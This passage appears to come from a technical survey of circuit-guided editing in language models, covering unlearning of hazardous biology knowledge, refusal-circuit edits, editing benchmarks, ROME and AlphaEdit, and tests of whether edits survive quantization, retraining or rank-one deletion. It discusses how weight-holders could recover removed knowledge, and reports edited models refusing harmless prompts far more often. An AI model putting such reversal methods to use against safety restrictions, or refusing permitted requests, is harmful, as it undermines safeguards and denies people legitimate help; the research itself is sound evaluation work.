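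Sadhu and colleagues' method, MANSU, concentrates the edit in a circuit and makes each change larger. It uses EAP-IG to rank MLP blocks by their effect on the answers to hazardous questions. It then trains the highest-ranked blocks so that the model answers those questions incorrectly, with a penalty for changing other predictions, and leaves alone the 1% of weights that matter most to retained knowledge. Finally, it enlarges any change smaller than the gap between 4-bit values to the size of that gap. About 3% of the model's weights end up changed. An appendix says the final step undoes the small changes instead of enlarging them, so it isn't certain which version produced the results.

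The table gives accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B on biological WMDP questions, where guessing would score 25%. Negative preference optimisation trains a model to assign the old answers lower probability than a frozen copy of it does. LUNAR redirects activations by training one matrix outside the circuit.

| Method | Full precision | After 4-bit quantization | MMLU | Circuit change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
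| Original model | 76.3% | not reported | 60.3% | 0 |
| Gradient ascent, all weights | 26.0% | 31.0% | 23.5% | 0.52 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 44.3% | 42.3% | 56.3% | 0.85 |
| LUNAR | 62.1% | 63.8% | 57.1% | 0.04 |
| MANSU | 43.0% | 39.0% | 57.3% | 1.14 |
| MANSU, random blocks | 50.0% | 47.6% | 47.0% | 0.74 |
| MANSU, lowest-ranked blocks | 55.1% | 57.9% | 45.1% | 0.51 |

MANSU's forgetting persisted after quantization, but the method only slightly outperformed negative preference optimization in this test. The model still answered 39% of the questions correctly. Qwen3 8B still had 58.1% accuracy after MANSU and quantization, so most of the knowledge was still available.

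Sadhu and colleagues conclude that quantization amplifies the forgetting, because accuracy fell by another 4 points. But they didn't report the original model's accuracy after quantization, which might fall too.

Changes to the random blocks also survived quantization, so survival seems to depend more on the size of the changes than on the circuit. Passing the quantization test is therefore weak evidence of removal, since a large enough override would also pass. The circuit's main benefit was a much higher MMLU score, although this comparison used only one random set.

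Sadhu and colleagues propose a more direct measure, shown in the last column. They run EAP-IG again on the edited model and add up how much the scores *s<sub>e</sub>* of the original circuit's connections have changed:

$$
\text{circuit change} = \frac{\sum_{e} \lvert s_e(\theta) - s_e(\theta') \rvert}{\sum_{e} \lvert s_e(\theta) \rvert}
$$

A value near 0 means that the circuit still works as before, and a value near 1 means that it no longer contributes to the answer. LUNAR's 0.04 therefore clearly indicates suppression. High values are harder to interpret because general damage also produces them. The measure also traces effects on the output, and Guo and colleagues found that knowledge can remain readable inside a model after edits guided by this kind of tracing.

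### Testing whether forgetting survives further training

In a more demanding test, researchers retrain the edited model on some of the forgotten material and test it on the rest. If the model recovers answers that weren't in the retraining data, the edit probably only blocked access to them. Guo and colleagues ran this kind of relearning test on facts about which sports athletes play.

Recovery after further training is weaker evidence that the knowledge remained in the model than recovery after quantization, because training adds information. A model might work out some answers from what it has just learned, or relearn a general skill such as the answer format. Giving the same training to a model that never had the knowledge would show how much recovery to expect from learning alone.

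Yu and colleagues tested a milder case, in which a developer continues training but wants to keep existing safeguards. They found a circuit for refusal and excluded it from training intended to make the model more helpful. The share of harmful prompts that the model handled safely fell from 95.0% to about 94.0%, whereas ordinary LoRA training lowered it to 89.3%. This method protects a restriction from accidental damage, but only if whoever trains the model chooses to leave the circuit alone.

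The main experiments on C-ΔΘ, CLUE and MANSU don't include retraining on related data, and those on C-ΔΘ and CLUE don't include quantization. Nobody has yet shown that a circuit-level restriction can withstand inputs designed against the edited model, or a determined effort to undo it by someone who has the weights. None of the evidence comes from models with more than 12 billion parameters.

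## Testing a finished edit

Researchers have tested edits to single facts far more thoroughly than edits guided by circuits, so most of what they know about how edits fail comes from work on ROME and its successors. The same tests apply to circuit-guided edits, which can also miss their target, affect other inputs or interfere with later edits. Researchers who use a circuit to guide an edit also have to show that the circuit helped.

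### Whether the model gives the new answer

On CounterFact, an edit that gives the new object a probability of 2% and the old one 1% counts as effective, even though the model would probably write something else. Meng and colleagues also reported the average difference between the two probabilities, which exposes edits that barely pass. Ripa and Davies (2026) used a stricter test in *CounterMoral*, where they edited moral judgements, such as changing what cheating on an exam illustrates from "dishonesty" to "creativity". They required the new judgement to be the model's most probable continuation.

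Many benchmarks use teacher forcing, which means they score an answer token by token and supply the correct earlier tokens at each step. This makes longer answers easier to get right. If the answer is "Buenos Aires", the model sees "Buenos" before it has to predict "Aires". Scoring also stops where the reference answer ends, so it misses any errors after that point. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) instead let edited models write their own answers to ordinary questions. Success rates fell to less than half of what earlier tests had reported, and the methods failed badly after a thousand successive edits. Anyone testing an edit should therefore read the model's full output, including any text after the answer.

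### Whether neighbouring facts survive

CounterFact's locality prompts are about subjects similar to the edited one but don't mention it, although the two often occur together in ordinary text. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) introduced CounterFact+, which puts the edited statement before each of these prompts. Suppose an edit changes a French speaker's mother tongue to English. In CounterFact, the edited model has to complete "The native language of Montesquieu is", and the answer should still be French. In CounterFact+, the same prompt follows a sentence saying that the edited person's mother tongue is English. This harder test revealed side effects that CounterFact had missed.

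The way ROME works may explain this. A neighbouring subject triggers its update only partly, but when the edited subject appears in the prompt, the update acts at full strength there, and later attention heads can copy the new object to the end of the text. An unedited model may also be more likely to output a word that has just appeared in the prompt, so a fair test compares the edited and unedited models on the same prompts.

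Broad ability tests are too coarse to replace this kind of test. In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, a single ROME edit changed the MMLU score by 0.06% and the score on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, by 0.41%. One edit can badly damage a few related facts while barely changing either score.

### Whether the consequences follow

An edit should also change some other answers. If it gives someone a new parent, that parent should usually become the parent of the person's siblings too. Cohen and colleagues (2023) call such consequences ripple effects. They are harder to test than paraphrases, because the tester has to work out what follows from the edit and what doesn't.

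MQuAKE tests edits with questions that require chaining facts together. Its 3,000-case version has questions that need two, three or four steps. For example, the football manager Fernando Santos is a citizen of Portugal, and the benchmark's records list Marcelo Rebelo de Sousa as Portugal's head of state and Javier Milei as Argentina's. If an edit makes Santos a citizen of Argentina, the model should name Milei when asked for the head of state of Santos's country of citizenship.

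| Question | Before the edit | After a successful edit |
|---|---|---|
| Which country is Santos a citizen of? | Portugal | Argentina |
| Who is the head of state of Santos's country of citizenship? | Rebelo de Sousa | Milei |
| Who is the head of state of Portugal? | Rebelo de Sousa | Rebelo de Sousa |
| Which country is Lionel Messi a citizen of? | Argentina | Argentina |

The first question tests efficacy, the second tests a consequence of the edit, and the last two test locality. A model that answers "Argentina" and then "Rebelo de Sousa" has learned the new answer without connecting it to related facts.

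This often happens. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* reports these accuracies, in percent, for GPT-2 XL after single edits. AlphaEdit is a later method in the same family as ROME and MEMIT. LoRA here means training the whole model on the new fact.

| Method | Direct question | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 61.5 | 17.8 | 9.8 | 8.5 |
| MEMIT | 46.8 | 12.5 | 5.7 | 6.5 |
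| AlphaEdit | 48.7 | 14.7 | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| LoRA | 52.9 | 42.0 | 15.1 | 16.6 |

After edits by the three methods that target a chosen location, the model mostly failed to use the new fact in two-step questions. LoRA did worse than ROME on the direct question but more than twice as well on two-step questions, so a higher efficacy score doesn't imply a more useful edit. ROME's 61.5% on the direct question is far below its 100% efficacy on CounterFact in the same model. The datasets and scoring differ, and one plausible cause of the gap is that producing an answer is harder than making it more probable than one alternative.

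Since unedited models also fail on many two-step questions, a cleaner test would use only chains that the original model completes correctly.

It can also be unclear what else should change in a model's output after an edit. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) imagine an edit that replaces Michael Jordan with Reggie Miller as the most valuable player of the 1998 basketball season. To be consistent, the model might now need to output that Miller played for Chicago, or that Jordan's team never reached the finals, and the edit does not determine which. The problem is worse for moral judgements. If an edit makes the model classify cheating on an exam as an example of creativity, it is hard to say how the model should classify plagiarism.

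Repairs to a circuit also have consequences to test, but these are new forms of the task rather than new facts. A repair to IOI should work with three names as well as two, and a repair to bracket counting should work in longer files. The reworded maths problems in the work on error circuits tested this.

### Whether the model survives many edits

A deployed model will need more than one edit, and early ROME edits sometimes caused a sudden collapse, after which the model could no longer write sensible text. A single edit could be enough. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) traced these collapses to a fault in the code. ROME's formula uses the key *k*<sub>∗</sub> several times, and it should be the same vector each time. The code used the key averaged over random prefixes in some places and the key from the bare prompt in others. With *k̄* for the averaged key and *k*<sub>0</sub> for the bare one, the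 update it computed was

$$
\frac{(v_\ast - Wk_0)\,(C^{-1}\bar{k})^{\top}}{(C^{-1}\bar{k})^{\top}k_0}
$$

The denominator is always positive when both keys are the same, but it can come close to zero when they differ, which makes the update very large. In the earlier two-input example, *C* had diagonal entries 4 and 1 and the key was (1, 1), so the denominator was 1.25. If the averaged key were (1, 1) but the bare key were (1, −0.15), the denominator would be 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.1, and the update for the same error would be 12.5 times as large.

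The corrected method, r-ROME, uses the averaged key throughout, and it caused no such collapse during long series of edits in the paper's experiments. The collapse had nothing to do with where the model stores facts. With r-ROME, the model still gradually forgets as edits accumulate. Nishi and colleagues also cite evidence that editing can harm reasoning as well as recall.

AlphaEdit (2025) tries to prevent this gradual damage by restricting the direction of the update. Let the columns of *K*<sub>0</sub> be the keys whose outputs should stay the same. AlphaEdit multiplies the update by a matrix *P* that projects onto the null space of the stored keys, meaning the directions that none of them use. Since *PK*<sub>0</sub> = 0,

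$$
(W + \Delta P)\,K_0 = WK_0 + \Delta\,(PK_0) = WK_0
$$

and every protected output stays exactly as it was, however many such updates one adds.

The same small memory shows the price. Suppose the model has stored only the key (1, 0), so *P* keeps the second input and discards the first. To make (1, 1) return (3, 1) instead of (1, 1), the update has to act through the second input alone:

$$
\Delta P = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}
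$$

The key (1, 0) still returns (1, 0), but the unprotected key (0, 1) now returns (2, 1). If the model had stored both keys, no unused direction would be left and the edit would be impossible. Real keys use nearly every direction a little, so the method has to treat rarely used directions as unused, which makes its protection only approximate.

Later tests of AlphaEdit are mixed. In the GPT-2 XL results above, it scored lower than ROME on both direct and multi-step questions. It changed CommonsenseQA scores slightly less than ROME did (0.25% against 0.41%) but MMLU scores slightly more (0.21% against 0.06%). These tests used single edits, where protection against accumulated damage matters least, so they don't refute the method's main claim. They do show that protecting old outputs doesn't help a model use the new fact.

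### What the damage looks like inside the model

Benchmarks can show that an edit harmed a model without showing how. Nishi and colleagues studied the cause in a setting where they knew every fact. They invented 2,048 entities and arranged them in three different circular orders. In each order, every entity had eight relations, one for each neighbour up to four steps away in either direction. They trained a two-layer transformer on random walks through these relations.

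The model's internal representations came to mirror the circles, with neighbouring entities close together. This is convenient because the model can use one arrangement to answer all eight kinds of question, but it also means that the facts aren't independent. Suppose the order runs 1, 2, 3, 4, and an edit makes 3 the entity after 1. The entity two steps after 1 should then be 4, and the one before 3 should be 1, but the edit doesn't determine where 2 belongs.

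They measured three things before and after such edits. The first was recall of facts from training. The second was compositional inference, in which the model has to follow several relations in a row. The third was logical inference, which they tested by leaving the direct form of some relations out of the training text. The model then had to infer, for example, a clockwise neighbour from the corresponding anticlockwise one.

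Editing with ROME distorted the representations of many entities besides the edited one, and sometimes destroyed the circle they formed. Nishi and colleagues call this representation shattering. The distortion grew with the distance on the circle between the old answer and the new one, and both recall and reasoning got worse. The researchers found similar effects in pretrained Llama and Mamba models for the days of the week, which these models also represent as a circle, and preliminary evidence of the same effects for countries and their cities.

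Their explanation is still a hypothesis. A two-layer model of an artificial world is far simpler than a language model, and the distortion that accompanies the damage may not be the damage's only cause. If the explanation is right, the choice of test edits matters. Benchmarks of false facts may exaggerate the harm from routine updates, since moving a university from Ankara to Glasgow is probably a larger change than replacing one chief executive with another. The explanation also suggests a way to check an edit without a benchmark, by comparing how the model represents related items before and after it.

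### Whether someone can find and undo the edit

Youssef and colleagues showed that ROME edits can be read from the edited weights. They made 600 edits, each inserting a known new object, and put each edited matrix into the model in turn, always with the same five meaningless tokens as input. They trained the other weights in that layer until the model output the object each edit had inserted. They then tested the model on new edits.

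| Model | Relations seen in training | New relations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| GPT-J | 97.6% | 94.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.5% | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2% | 87.5% |

Edits made with r-ROME were nearly as easy to read, so fixing the code didn't hide them. Youssef and colleagues attribute the high accuracy mainly to overfitting, since editing gives the new object an excessively high probability. The main tests used one edit per model. The method reveals only the new object, so an investigator would still have to work out which subject it belongs to.

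One method for undoing edits deletes the largest rank-one pieces of the edited matrix, and how well it works depends on how much the edit stands out. In GPT-2 XL, the largest piece had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with ROME's update, where 1 means the same direction. The similarity was 0.77 in GPT-J and only 0.20 in Llama 3 8B, where the edit was spread over several pieces.

Deleting these pieces removed planted answers more reliably than it restored the original ones. After Youssef and colleagues deleted 15 pieces in Llama 3, the planted answer remained in only 6.5% of cases, but about 14% of answers matched neither the planted one nor the original. In Qwen2.5, about a quarter of the planted answers remained. They extended the approach to MEMIT and AlphaEdit, but not to edits that train many heads and blocks at once. A developer who relies on such an edit as a restriction should test whether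 it withstands this kind of deletion, as well as the quantization and further training discussed earlier.

### Whether the choice of components mattered

An edit can pass all these tests even if targeting the circuit contributed nothing to its success. A fair test should compare the edit with both a matched random control and a baseline given the same resources, such as ordinary fine-tuning with the same data, number of trainable weights and tuning effort. The baseline shows whether an easier method would have done as well.

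Matching the random control to the circuit in number and type of components isn't always enough. If the circuit lies mostly in the early layers and the random set is spread over all layers, editing the circuit might work better only because early layers are a better place to edit. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) therefore drew the random controls in *Faithfulness to Refusal* from the same layers as the circuit, in the same numbers.

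They made models refuse harmful requests without training, by setting chosen rows of weight matrices to zero. Each row produces one output value. They used attribution methods to estimate how strongly each row pushed the model towards complying rather than refusing, and looked for rows with a stronger push on harmful prompts than on matched harmless ones. They penalised rows that matter to ordinary text. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B refused harmful prompts when they chose rows with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes an importance score backwards from the output, one layer at a time. The last column averages three random draws.

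| Category | Rows set to zero | Chosen rows | Random rows, same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81.4% | 27.4% |
| Crime | 2% | 92.6% | 26.4% |
| Sexual content | 1% | 49.8% | 4.3% |
| Medical advice | 10% | 76.8% | 0.3% |
| Legal advice | 10% | 56.0% | 0.5% |

The choice of rows matters. The control used settings picked for LRP, the weakness Wang and Veitch identified in other random controls. But Eswar and colleagues also searched separately for the best settings for random rows, and those rows still produced at most 38% refusals in this model.

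The unedited model already refused 48.8% of the hateful requests, and zeroing random rows lowered that rate. Zeroing the chosen rows produced a refusal rate 54 points above the control's but only about 33 points above the original model's. An edit's effect should be measured against the original model, and the control should be used to estimate how much of that effect depends on the choice of components.

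An edit can beat a control and still be unusable. The edits for hate and crime lowered accuracy on school maths problems by 22 to 34 points. On harmless prompts that sound dangerous, refusals rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%. The edits for medical and legal advice, which removed up to a tenth of the rows, reduced maths accuracy to about zero. Eswar and colleagues say the edited models are for diagnosis, not deployment.

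It also doesn't show that the chosen rows are the only ones that work. Eswar and colleagues repeated the experiment with integrated gradients, the averaging that EAP-IG applies to connections. The top 1% of rows ranked by this method overlapped with LRP's by only 3–6%, yet both sets produced refusals. The better method depended on the model.

The same paper also warns against trusting a ranking just because it is stable. Ranking rows by their average activation produced nearly the same order from 8 examples as from 128, with a rank correlation of 0.994. But when Eswar and colleagues zeroed the 30% of rows ranked lowest by this method in the Llama 3.1 8B base model, the model's perplexity rose to about 140,000. A combination of LRP and integrated gradients was less stable, with a correlation of 0.945, but zeroing the rows it ranked lowest gave a perplexity of 66.

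### When a circuit helps and when it doesn't

Random rows failed in this experiment, but when Nur'aini and colleagues trained random heads on new languages, those did about as well as a circuit. The reason may be that a circuit's importance depends on what it is used for. In three studies by Seth and colleagues, it varied between pruning, quantization and fine-tuning.

In the first, they deleted the 30% of attention heads and MLP blocks in Llama 3.2 3B Instruct that each method ranked lowest, then tested the model on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The original model scored 75.5%, and its perplexity on ordinary text was 11. Taylor, magnitude and Wanda are standard pruning scores that don't involve circuits. Taylor uses gradients, magnitude uses the sizes of weights, and Wanda combines those sizes with activations. The third column is the share of accuracy retained multiplied by 75.5%.

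| How components were ranked | Accuracy retained | Resulting accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 102.7% | 77.5% | 94 |
| IBCircuit | 98.6% | 74.4% | 156 |
| EAP-GP | 92.7% | 70.0% | 56 |
| EAP | 86.6% | 65.4% | 90 |
| EAP-IG | 57.1% | 43.1% | 36 |
| Random | 51.9% | 39.2% | 340,000 |
| CD-T | 50.2% | 37.9% | 1,407 |
| Magnitude | 50.1% | 37.8% | 3,335 |
| Wanda | 50.1% | 37.8% | 13,000 |

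A model that retains half its accuracy on yes-or-no questions scores below the 50% that guessing would give. By that standard, EAP-IG also failed, although it is the most widely used method in the editing studies and had the lowest perplexity here. The best circuit method came close to Taylor but did not beat it.

Across ten ways of ranking components, higher faithfulness scores under patching tended to go with worse accuracy after pruning (a rank correlation of −0.78). Choosing the most faithful circuit would therefore have tended to mean choosing a poor one for pruning.

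In the second study, Seth and colleagues stored most weights at 3-bit precision and used each ranking to choose which 5% to protect. Faithfulness under patching did not correlate significantly with the accuracy retained (correlation of 0.23, *p* = 0.55). Faithfulness under zero ablation did (0.73, *p* = 0.031), perhaps because zeroing resembles the errors that quantization introduces. With only nine rankings, these results are suggestive at best.

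The third study, on fine-tuning, is the most directly relevant to repair. Seth and colleagues trained the same model on 500 BoolQ questions, changing either the highest-ranked 30% of components, a random 30%, or all of them. Accuracy before training was 41.3% under the scoring used here.

| Ranking | Chosen 30% | Random 30% | Whole model | Perplexity: chosen / random / whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
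| IBCircuit | 69.7% | 66.7% | 67.7% | 12.1 / 11.7 / 14.2 |
| EAP-IG | 67.0% | 66.3% | 66.3% | 12.0 / 13.9 / 20.6 |
| EAP | 65.3% | 65.7% | 68.3% | 14.1 / 13.8 / 22.0 |
| Taylor | 69.0% | 66.3% | 66.3% | 11.6 / 13.9 / 20.6 |

The largest advantage for a circuit over random components was 3 points, while the standard error of even a single score on a test of 300 questions is about 2.7 points. Over 16 combinations of ranking and model, the average difference was −0.1 points. Training only part of the model protected its general language ability, but training a random part protected it about as well.

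Seth and colleagues explain the pattern by whether the model can compensate for a poor choice of component. Deleting an important component removes the ability it supported. Training a less suitable component can still work, because gradient descent can often find another way to produce the answer. Zeroing rows to cause refusals resembles pruning, since the model cannot adapt afterwards. Choosing the right components should therefore matter most for deletions and fixed changes, and least for training with ample data.

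MCircKE may be an exception because it trained on a single statement, which contains little information about how the fact connects to others. Its random control is too weak to settle this.

All three studies belong to a larger audit, *Faithfulness is not actionability* (2026), which covers ten rankings, two models and two tasks. The fine-tuning average above comes from that wider set, while the pruning figures come from one model, one task and one random seed. Seth and colleagues report that the relation between faithfulness and pruning performance changes sign between tasks. Faithful circuits therefore aren't reliably worse for pruning, but a faithfulness score can't replace a test of the finished model.

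### What to report

Averages can conceal the damage that matters most. Suppose an edited model retains 99.4% of its original performance on average over eight benchmarks, all weighted equally. One benchmark may have fallen by 4.8% while the other seven stayed the same:

$$
\frac{7 \times 100 + 95.2}{8} = 99.4
$$

If some of the others improved, the fall could be even larger. Liu and colleagues also used eight benchmarks to check what their repairs preserved. A reader deciding whether to use such a repair needs the individual scores, because a 4.8% loss might be acceptable in trivia but not in medicine.

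A report of a circuit-level edit should contain at least the following:

- the intended change, the consequences that should follow from it and the behaviour that should stay fixed, all written down before the edit;
- the discovery method and its data, with each of the six choices that Miller and colleagues list for the ablation;
- the number of weights changed, not just the number of components, and the size of the changes;
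- answers the model wrote freely, on the original prompts, paraphrases and new forms of the task, next to the unedited model's answers;
- every benchmark score before and after the edit, with the worst loss stated as well as the average;
- several random controls matched by number, type and layer, and ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, all tuned as carefully as the edit itself;
- results from repeated discovery runs and from at least one other model;
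- results after many edits, further training and quantization, and after an attempt to reverse the edit if it is meant as a restriction.
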